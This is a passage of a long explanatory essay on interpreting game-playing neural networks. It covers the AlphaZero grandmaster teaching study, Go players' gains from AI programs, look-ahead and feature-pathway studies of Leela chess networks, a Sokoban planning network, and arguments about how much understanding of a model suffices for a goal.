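The researchers compared their AI students with a control group, but they describe no control group for the grandmasters. They could have asked other players to study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions between the two tests. If those players had improved just as much, the particular concepts would have contributed little to the grandmasters' improvement.

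This could happen if seeing AlphaZero's answers encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. That may be true, but the grandmasters could also have learned what kind of moves AlphaZero tends to play. They tended to consider forcing attacks where AlphaZero chose slower moves, and anyone who noticed this could have used it on many of the later puzzles without learning any of the concepts.

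Kim said in her talk that coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players of this standard one new thing, so she found the improvement remarkable. The same fact could equally be a reason to suspect that the players learned something simpler in an hour.

The players also got different puzzles before and after the lesson. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither set was likely to be much harder overall. But each set had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so a few easy ones could account for much of a player's gain. Giving half the players the sets in the opposite order would have helped control for this.

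It also isn't obvious that AlphaZero's move should always count as the right answer. The researchers did not require it to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly tactical puzzles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero as Black chose a pawn move that leads straight to a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also draw but give a human opponent a chance to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "Practically definitely a wrong move." AlphaZero doesn't factor in that chance, because it chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself. A grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero in such a position may have a different aim.

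The scoring could also have missed some learning. Schut and colleagues report that after the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different move, and these answers counted as wrong.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a review on the chess site Lichess, raises a more basic objection. The reviewer suspects that the grandmasters missed moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lacked concepts. Players often recognise an idea but reject it because they overlook a critical move later. The 9.Bg5 puzzle fits this explanation well. The grandmaster surely knew that a bishop can provoke a pawn move, but seeing the full value of doing so here requires finding a queen sacrifice several moves later.

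This would explain why the grandmasters did badly at first, but not why they improved, since an hour of study wouldn't have made them calculate much better. The researchers also chose only puzzles in which the finished network's policy preferred a different move from the weaker version's, which is partial evidence against this explanation. It suggests that the finished network had learned something relevant to the position that did not depend on running the search, although the network may do some calculating of its own.

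### A concept that was not learned

One of the concepts that a grandmaster failed to learn is a better candidate for a real gap in human knowledge. It involves playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. Before the lesson, the grandmaster solved one of the concept's puzzles by advancing a pawn in front of the king, and understood the general plan but not all of AlphaZero's follow-up.

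In a puzzle after the lesson, AlphaZero chose to advance a pawn on the other side of the board. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could keep the extra material by replying with a rook move. AlphaZero's line includes the same reply, but AlphaZero evaluates the rook as badly placed there and keeps advancing the pawn. The grandmaster and AlphaZero seem to have differed over how good the resulting position was rather than which moves were possible.

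Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster didn't learn the concept, and suggest that people give more weight to things like king safety than the network does. They think the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples. Kim said there were some concepts that none of the experts learned. Because each concept had so few puzzles and different players saw different concepts, nobody can tell whether the obstacle was the concept, the teaching or the particular positions.

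Even where the teaching worked, the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. The researchers used the vectors to choose the positions, but they don't report whether these positions taught the grandmasters more than ones chosen more simply, such as those where AlphaZero and strong players disagree. Looking inside the network may therefore have made little difference.

### What Go players learned from the programs

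Go players have been learning from programs' moves for years without looking inside the networks. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises several studies of the results. In one of them, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off less than two years after the release, at about two points above its old level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

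Shin and colleagues found something close to a control group in Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

The next question is whether the players learned ideas or memorised moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares moves from 300 years of human games with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement had been increasing for a long time, but it rose steeply after 2017, possibly because players copied the program's solutions. Studies of this kind generally judge human moves against a program's, so memorising a strong opening would improve a player's measured quality even if the player didn't know why it was strong.

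But players seem to have done more than copy the programs. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that players' moves had also become more novel, and that novelty was associated with better decisions after the programs arrived. Bilalić and colleagues take this to mean that the programs helped players devise strategies nobody had explored before. Some of these moves, though, may have been new to human play but come straight from a program.

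Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect. He analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, mostly looking at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. He also mapped the first 50 moves of a sample of games and found that existing openings had expanded somewhat, but no new families of openings had appeared. By contrast, players in the early twentieth century tried many radically new openings, most of which later disappeared.

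These results don't necessarily conflict, because a player can begin a game conventionally and then play something new. They suggest that superhuman programs refined professional opening play without overturning it.

The evidence from chess is mixed. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players. They write in their abstract that programs based on neural networks have not yet had a significant impact on the best players, but in their introduction they describe marked improvements in the late 2010s, when those programs arrived. They also quote Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, who said in 2019 that under AlphaZero's influence he had become "a very different player in terms of style". A change of style need not make a player's moves better, and the top players had already been learning from superhuman programs for years.

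### New words for machine concepts

Neither the grandmasters nor the Go players had a name for what they had learned. Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach without naming the concepts, and relied on their students to work out what the puzzles had in common. They suspect that a truly novel concept may need a new word, because describing it in existing words will make it sound like an existing idea.

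Kim thinks people will have to expand their vocabulary to communicate with machines, and that this may be the only way. She imagines her son learning the new words at school, as children now learn mathematics.

Schut and colleagues also suggest making the lessons interactive. A player who doesn't understand why AlphaZero rejected her move could play it and see how AlphaZero responds. In 2025, Kim and various co-authors developed both ideas for language models, proposing to coin words for machine concepts and to build models that actively teach their users. Unlike AlphaZero, which can answer only with moves and evaluations, a language model can discuss what it means.

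A new word could still give people a false sense of understanding. At Kim's talk, someone in the audience asked how to stop people from replacing a complex concept with a simpler one. The questioner gave the example of the p-value, a statistical measure that even people who use it often misinterpret. Kim said she didn't have an answer, and that researchers needed to study people as much as machines.

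In chess, at least, researchers could test whether a word keeps its meaning by teaching it to several players using examples, then asking each of them to pick out new positions where the concept applies. The word would have kept its meaning if the players' choices matched one another and the network's vector. The grandmaster study tested only whether players chose AlphaZero's moves, so it can't show whether they would recognise the concepts behind those moves.

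## Tracing how a chess network computes its move

To explain how a chess network computes a move, researchers have to do more than find a concept in its activations. They have to find the activations that the move depends on and work out how each layer's activations lead to the next layer's.

Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, partly because its newer networks are transformers that keep a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, attention heads copy information between squares. Each head calculates a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much to copy. A feed-forward part then processes each square by itself. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Researchers can therefore study what the network has stored at a particular square, such as h4, and where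 that information goes.

### Look-ahead without search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a Leela network works out future moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position. The network they studied has 15 layers and 109 million weights. They estimated that, without search, it plays clearly worse than the best human players.

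The researchers needed positions that a rule of thumb would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with only one winning move, and discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the winning side's moves. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave less than 50 per cent to any of those moves, because there is little reason to look for the winning line in a network that hasn't found it. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

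In one position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect the probability it assigns to moving the knight to g6.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that sharply lowered the winning move's probability in Leela's policy but hardly affected the small network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position.

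They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the first and third moves' landing squares and the altered square, patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 37. In later layers, the first move's landing square became the most important, as one would expect if the network had carried information there from the third move's square.

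One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry some of this information. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and in 29.8 per cent of puzzles the largest was the one that copies information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a large effect for one of the about 1.5 million attention weights the network calculates for each position. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, and other heads probably do the same job in many of them.

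Jenner and colleagues also found that 78 of the 360 heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They suspected the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from copying information out of the third move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

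Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the first's. It was right 92 per cent of the time on new puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The result applies only to puzzles that Leela had solved, but the interventions make it unlikely that the probe relied on information irrelevant to the network's choice.

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker where the squares differed, and in those puzzles the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than all the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some tactical positions. They did not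 test whether it compares different lines of play, and they do not describe its algorithm.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several lines, and that how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

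### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the same Leela network with the logit lens, which applies the network's final policy calculation to the activations after each layer to show which move it would choose if it stopped there. Playing strength grew with depth, from a rating of 1,082 after layer 10 to 2,268 for the whole network. In many puzzles, though, the network chose the winning move at a middle layer and a different move at the end.

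Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these dropped solutions, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the dropped solutions lead to checkmate. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the puzzles with dropped solutions, they found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The network had apparently looked ahead as usual but then played a different move.

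The network replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3 per cent of these puzzles. The researchers found that the late layers increasingly favoured safety. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. This shows that a preference for safety can decide the move, but it is weaker evidence that the preference caused each failure. Because 87.3 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice, pushing the network towards aggressive moves would probably recover many of them whatever the cause.

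Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles. A reliable explanation also has to include whatever competes with look-ahead, which could be anywhere in the network.

### Replacing the layers with readable features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the calculation through every layer of BT4, a newer Leela network. Its individual activations are hard to interpret because the network stores more features than it has activations, so each activation helps represent many features. Researchers call this superposition.

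A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It shows what the activations contain, but not how the network computed them. Lin and colleagues instead used transcoders, which learn to imitate the feed-forward part of a layer. A transcoder receives the same input *x* for a square and has to produce nearly the same output *y*, using only a few features:

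z = TopK(W·x + b)

y ≈ D·z + d

The first line gives each of 16,384 features a score, keeps the 30 highest and sets the rest to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining feature's fixed list of numbers by its score, then adds the results and a constant *d* to get the output. If only two features were active, with scores of 2 and 0.5, the output would be twice the first feature's list plus half the second's, plus *d*. Because the output is a sum, a researcher can see exactly what each feature contributed.

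Transcoders don't cover attention, which moves information between squares. An ordinary attention head copies a list of numbers that may belong to several features. Lin and colleagues trained a replacement called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, made of many smaller heads that each copy a single number. They treat each head as a feature too, and can see how much every square contributed to it. Each layer again has 16,384 of these features, with 30 active on each square. Over 15 layers, the transcoders and Lorsa together provide 491,520 features.

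Lin and colleagues then link features into what they call a reasoning pathway for a given move:

1. They take each feature that is active in the position, subtract its contribution from the network's activations, and record how much the probability of the move changes.
2. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in their main example.
3. For each pair of these, they remove the feature in the earlier layer and measure how much the one in the later layer changes. If it changes by more than 10 per cent, they draw an arrow between them.

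They make these changes in Leela itself. So if removing a feature's contribution lowers a move's probability, the drop is real even where the replacements imitate the layers imperfectly, though the features' labels are less certain.

### How accurate the replacements and labels are

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare the output of each replacement with the output of the part it replaces. The error was always less than 30 per cent of the original output's size, and the explained variance was always above 0.6. Explained variance, which works like the r² of a probe, is the more informative figure because reproducing what is the same in every position does not raise it. In the worst cases, the features could miss nearly 40 per cent of the variation between positions and squares. The attention replacements in the middle layers did worst.

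These figures are for each part separately. Lin and colleagues do not report how well the network would play with every part replaced at once, when errors from the early layers would feed into the later ones.

They checked labels by writing a rule for each feature, such as "an opponent's knight stands on this square", and comparing the rule with up to 1,000 activations. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active.

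| What the feature is supposed to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The square where the preferred move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Squares an opponent's rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

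The labels fit simple facts almost perfectly but are much less reliable for tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to features that are more specific than the rules used to describe them. For example, a network may use separate features for different kinds of mate threat, so each would be inactive during most mate threats. This is plausible, but it would mean that nobody has yet described what each of those features specifically responds to. The researchers publish these figures for 21 features, chosen as interpretable examples, so the figures don't show how many of the other 491,499 have good labels.

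Three chess players also rated samples of features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. For complexity, transcoder features scored 2.25, Lorsa features 2.54, and neurons 1.45. Both kinds of feature are evidently much easier to interpret than neurons, though the players found most of them fairly simple.

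### A checkmate that the network undervalues

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White can checkmate with Qxh7+, capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and a black knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from reaching h7. But BT4's policy gives Qxh7+ a probability of only 28.8 per cent. It gives 35.8 per cent to fxg7+, in which a pawn captures the knight, and 26.1 per cent to Qxd7, a different queen capture. Without search, BT4 finds 99.6 per cent of mates in one, so this failure is rare.

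The checkmate works only because the bishop covers h7, and the pathway includes three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that copy information from d3 to h7. Blocking this copying in all three lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. Lin and colleagues think the drop was small because other layers contain similar information. When they then subtracted twice the features' normal contribution, the probability fell to 0.7 per cent. But this leaves a negative amount of each feature, which may never occur in a real position, so the larger drop is weaker evidence than the smaller one.

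Lin and colleagues also ran a more specific test, using a feature for squares that an opponent's rook defends along its row. In this position, the feature is correctly active on g7 but not on h7. They copied its activation to h7 to make the network treat the pawn there as defended. If the explanation is right, the network should then be less likely to play Qxh7+, since the rook could take the queen. The move's probability fell to 9.3 per cent. A feature for queen checks supported along a diagonal became inactive, and the activation of one for checkmating squares fell by 31.5 per cent. These changes fit the chess logic well, which makes this the most convincing part of the example. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 for comparison would have made the evidence stronger, but Lin and colleagues don't report doing so.

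They also tried to explain why the network undervalues the checkmate. White has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate, yet removing the pawn from the board makes the network choose Qxh7+. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn has nearly the same effect.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from g2 | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
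| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network puts too much weight on defence, which they call "defensive fixation". They argue that when the pawn is on g2, the network treats White's queen as protected and White's position as secure, which biases it towards cautious moves.

Their tests of the intermediate steps support only a small part of this explanation. Removing the pawn feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges on h3, where White's queen stands, by 37 per cent. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature itself, the probability of Qxh7+ rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 when they removed the pawn feature. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature also raised the probability of Qxd7 by two points, whereas removing the pawn feature had reduced it almost to zero.

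Another test concerned a feature for threats from an opponent's rook or queen. This feature moved from g2 to g7 when the pawn feature was removed. Copying it to g7 in the original position lowered the probability of fxg7+ only from 35.8 to 32.6 per cent, which accounts for little of the fall to 1.2 per cent that needs explaining.

So the pawn clearly affects the move, and the researchers can identify the feature that detects it. But anyone could have discovered the pawn's influence by taking it off the board. The pathway was supposed to explain how the pawn affects the move, and most of that explanation is still missing. The preference for safety found in the older Leela network makes defensive fixation more plausible in general, but it doesn't show how the network got from the pawn to the move in this position.

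### Mostly separate calculations for each move

Pathways also show how much the network's calculations for different moves overlap. In a sample of positions, Lin and colleagues listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, 7 per cent of the distinct features across the two lists appeared in both, or about 13 features. When the network rated one move much higher than the other, the overlap was only 1.6 per cent.

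In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature from one move's pathway changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1 per cent on average, and features in the rival move's pathway by 1.8 per cent.

This suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this, because the final calculation for each move uses the activations of only two squares. The overlap was larger, at 13.7 per cent, when both moves started from the same square.

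The separation means that an explanation of one move may not need to include everything about the others. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a network one part at a time, although each pathway may still be complicated.

In another position, White again sacrifices a knight on g6 to give checkmate with a rook on h4. The pathway for the knight's move includes a group of features for the rook's attack from h4 and an attention feature that carries this information back to g6. Jenner and colleagues found the same backward flow, but this pathway also includes readable features on either side of it.

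A harder position shows the limits of reading pathways. BT4 gives a probability of 42.7 per cent to a knight sacrifice on e5. It is the only move that keeps White's advantage, and even a player rated over 2,100 might miss it. Lin and colleagues find several sensible reasons for the move in the pathway, including an open line for a rook and a later queen check on f7. But they report no interventions to test these reasons, so the pathway doesn't establish that BT4 favours the move because of them.

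### Heads that change with the position and the player

Researchers can reuse a label for part of a network only if that part does the same job in other positions. Monroe and colleagues found that a part's job can change during a game. In their Chessformer design, which Leela now uses, each attention weight is the sum of a geometric score, which mostly reflects how squares relate to one another on the board, and a score that mostly reflects the pieces and the position as a whole. In one Leela head, the geometric scores cover many kinds of piece movement early in the game but concentrate on the king's moves late in it. A researcher who looked only at endgames might call it a king head, which would be wrong for openings.

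Monroe and colleagues also trained a transcoder on two of the eight layers of Maia-3, a Chessformer network that predicts human players' moves. They annotated the first 20 features from each layer, out of 8,192 in all. The features are in arbitrary order, so this is a fairer sample than a selection of good examples. Many matched ideas such as forks and pins, and some became clear only when the researchers looked at which squares activated them. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

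Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so researchers can make it imitate a weaker or stronger player without changing its weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* tests what this does to its attention heads, using a version with 23 million weights. The study mainly concerns forks, in which one piece attacks the opponent's king and queen at the same time. At each rating from 700 to 2,500, in steps of 100, the researcher removed the network's 128 heads one at a time and measured how much the score for the fork changed. He then calculated the average depth of the effect:

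average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

For example, if the heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 had a total effect of 1, the average depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth increased at every step, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contributions of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew fourfold to eightfold. At 2,500, those two heads accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect.

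Quiet moves and blunders also shifted to deeper layers, so only part of the change is specific to forks. Longer look-ahead alone doesn't explain the change either, since the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves. Removing heads one at a time could also miss heads that do the same work, as the bishop features in BT4 seem to do. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a mechanism found at one rating works the same way at another.

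### A fuller account of a Sokoban network

Researchers have described planning much more completely in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes every box on a grid onto a marked target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps some activations from one step to the next.

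Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's activations contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network stores and builds its plan. The network has 96 channels, and each holds one number for every square of the grid. In many of these channels, a high number means a box on that square will be pushed in a particular direction. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is high on the first two squares of the box's route and a "right" channel is high on the next two. Some channels store pushes in the near future and others store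 later ones, so the plan can send two boxes through the same square at different times.

The researchers sorted all 96 channels by hand. They found that 59 describe the paths of boxes or the player and 16 mark objects or the next action, but they could not label the other 21. To test the classification, they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did the same to 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered it by 41.3 per cent. They could also change the network's next action by rewriting a plan, which worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels and 53.2 per cent of the time with the channels for the player's own path.

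Because the plan is stored so directly, the researchers could read how the network builds it from the weights that connect the channels:

1. The network starts short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. One set of weights extends each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker weights allow turns, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
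3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that has reached a dead end and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
4. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

If this account is right, strengthening the weights that extend paths should help the network plan longer routes. After the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40 by 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. One puzzle doesn't show that the change works in general, but correctly predicting the effect of changing the weights is a demanding test, and none of the chess studies attempts anything like it.

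Several things probably made this possible. Taufeeque and colleagues emphasise that individual channels represent the plan, so they did not have to separate mixed features before reading the weights. They found similar channels in four other networks trained from different random seeds, so the channels were not an accident of one training run. Because the network also applies the same weights at every square and every step, one rule for extending a path explains much of its behaviour, whereas the arrows in a chess pathway apply to one move in one position.

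Sokoban also makes the network easier to study, because a plan is a route that the player goes on to follow, so researchers can compare the plan with what happens next. A chess network has to allow for an opponent, and most of the lines it considers are never played. The Sokoban network also had only 96 channels to inspect. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partially reverse-engineered it.

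### What the chess studies have not covered

The look-ahead results come from 2.5 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues started with, and the puzzles were themselves unusual positions with a single winning move. These experiments don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Lin and colleagues measured how much pathways overlap across many positions, but interpreted only a few pathways in detail.

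Even those pathways leave out most of the calculation. With 30 features active on each square in each of the 30 replacement modules, one position produces up to 57,600 feature activations, and the pathway in the checkmate example keeps 200 of them. Many of the rest may be irrelevant, but features with small individual effects can have a large combined effect. Examining all 491,520 features for five minutes each would take one person about 20 working years, and Lin and colleagues report that language models still can't label them reliably. Some features may not have a simple description.

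The chess networks in these studies are all transformers that store information square by square, and the researchers relied heavily on that. Lin and colleagues think their method would work on any transformer but tested it on only one network. AlphaZero's original network and AlphaGo Zero's used a different design.

None of this work explains Leela's search. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, made a start by comparing positions from lines the search preferred with positions from lines it rejected. He trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the features both kinds of line share from those that distinguish them. Some of the features he picked out seemed to concern piece safety or rook threats. But a classifier that used all the features to tell preferred lines from rejected ones scored only 0.58, where 1 is perfect and guessing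 would score about 0.5 if the two kinds were equally common.

The lack of an account of search matters even for the failures that researchers have traced. In 97 per cent of the puzzles where the older Leela network dropped the winning move, its value estimate was higher after that move than after the one its policy chose. A one-move search would therefore usually have favoured the winning move.

The same is true of the checkmate on h7. Qxh7+ has a probability of 28.8 per cent, so with *c* set to 1 in the search rule, the search would try it within about 20 simulations, even if the other moves seemed completely winning. It would then find that the game was over, give the move the highest possible value, and almost certainly play it.

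## How much understanding is enough for a goal

Nobody knows how a pawn on g2 makes Leela's network undervalue a checkmate, but some goals don't require that explanation. Someone who only wants the program to play the mate can switch on the search. Most of the work remains for anyone who wants to learn how the network weighs attack against defence.

Kim builds her reply to sceptics on this difference. In her 2021 tutorial she put up the *Wired* essay on knowledge we'll never understand and asked whether interpretability is possible at all. She answered that it is not about understanding "all bits and bytes of the model for all data points", but about knowing enough for one's goals. This leaves Weinberger's main claim standing, since some of what machines know may well stay out of reach. Kim denies only that this makes interpretability hopeless. Spelled out, her argument is:

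1. People want an explanation of a model for the sake of some goal.
2. Reaching that goal requires only some of the facts about the model.
3. One can tell whether an explanation supplied those facts by measuring how well people do at the goal with its help.
4. So an explanation can be enough even if it leaves out most of what the model does.

The conclusion needs only the first two premises. The third keeps it honest, because without a measurement anyone could call any explanation good enough.

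For some goals, no explanation is needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of sorting mail by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft. People use such systems without an explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because people trust the systems after long testing. Kim adds in slides that an explanation can be unwelcome if it helps people game the system.

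### Better off with it, or able to rely on it

Kim's slides compare a good explanation to a hammer that isn't perfect but is good enough for the job, and their test is "I'm better off having this tool". In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, she set a different standard, understanding a model "just enough to safely use the tool". An explanation can leave its user better off without giving them enough understanding to use the model safely.

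Her chain saw example from the interview shows how. She doesn't fully understand how a chain saw works, but the manual lists what to be careful of, so she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw. Suppose the manual left out kickback, which happens when the tip of the saw catches on something and the saw is thrown back at the user. A reader would still be better off with this manual than with none, but would not know enough to use the saw safely. Real manuals cover kickback because engineers understand the mechanism and many people have had accidents. With a new neural network, engineers don't have that understanding, and there is no history of accidents to learn from.

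An invented example shows the difference in numbers. A network approves 10,000 machine parts a month, 100 of which are faulty. Researchers find a feature that is usually active when the network approves a faulty part, and they build a detector from it. The detector flags 80 of the 100 faulty parts and wrongly flags 198 (2 per cent) of the 9,900 good ones, for a total of 278. Inspecting a part costs £50 and always reveals any fault.

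| Policy | Faulty parts used | Parts inspected | Total cost if a faulty part costs £1,000 | Total cost if a faulty part costs £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the network | 100 | 0 | £100,000 | £100 million |
| Inspect flagged parts | 20 | 278 | £33,900 | £20 million |
| Inspect every part | 0 | 10,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |

The factory is better off with the detector than without it, whether the parts go into washing machines or aircraft engines. Using the detector is the cheapest policy for washing machine parts, but for aircraft engine parts it is far worse than inspecting everything. The two policies break even when a faulty part costs about £24,300. A customer who demanded no more than one faulty part in 10,000 would reject the detector whatever a faulty part cost, because about one in 500 of the parts in use would still be faulty.

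So "better off" always means better off than with a particular alternative. If the factory had been inspecting every part and stopped because the detector looked convincing, it would have used 20 faulty parts that inspection would have caught.

### Questions, conditions and error rates

Whether an explanation is enough for a goal depends on which questions it must answer, under what conditions, and how often it may be wrong. In the factory, the question is whether an approved part is faulty. The condition is that the parts resemble those the researchers tested, and the error rates are 20 per cent for faulty parts and 2 per cent for good ones. If the factory changes its supplier, the feature may no longer accompany the mistake, and the managers could no longer rely on the old error rates.

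The same evidence can be enough for one question and not for another. Jenner and colleagues' tests show that Leela's network sometimes looks ahead, but they aren't enough to predict its move, because the network sometimes discards a winning move it has found.

The permitted error rate also determines how much testing is necessary. A detector that misses one case in 10,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 random tests without an error, and about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000. Random tests rarely cover the exceptions that an opponent might find by searching for them, as people have done with Go programs.

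### Testing an explanation with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation. The most direct has real experts do the real task. One example in Kim's slides is a system that learned from more than 50,000 operations to warn anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall. It showed the risk and the factors behind it, and anaesthetists did better with its help. This is the right kind of test, although the summary Kim quotes does not show how much showing the factors helped beyond the warning alone.

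Cheaper tests use ordinary people and simplified tasks. Researchers can show participants an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the output to be different. In one experiment described in Kim's slides, participants had to find the odd one out among groups of image patches that an algorithm had sorted into concepts. They succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But when participants were asked to name a concept, only 56 per cent used the same name.

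The cheapest tests of an explanation method involve no people. Researchers can paste the same object, such as a dog, into pictures of forests, bedrooms and kitchens, and train a network to name the scene. Because the dog appears equally often in every kind of scene, it doesn't help the network name the scene, so a method that highlights the dog as important is wrong. Kim sees no point in testing a method on people until it has passed tests like this.

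All three kinds of test have appeared in the chess research. Lin and colleagues checked their replacement layers with the two kinds that don't use a real task, and the grandmaster study comes closest to the kind that does. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a test on a real task should also include explanations produced by humans as a baseline. In the grandmaster study, the baseline could have been an hour with a good coach.

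The three kinds of evaluation can give conflicting results. A layer that reproduces 90 per cent of the variation in the original may help a player no more than one that reproduces 60 per cent. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that which cheap measures suit which real tasks is an open problem. They propose a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and the results in the cells, which researchers could use to learn what makes tasks alike. They admit that filling it in would be expensive, because every cell needs its own experiment.

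### Simplifications that aren't strictly true

So far, partial understanding has meant a true account of part of a network. Some philosophers would also accept accounts that are not strictly true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim for understanding, which lets them relax the requirement that an explanation be true. He thinks this requirement is impossible to meet for many machine learning models. He recommends approximation models, which are simpler models that behave roughly like the original.

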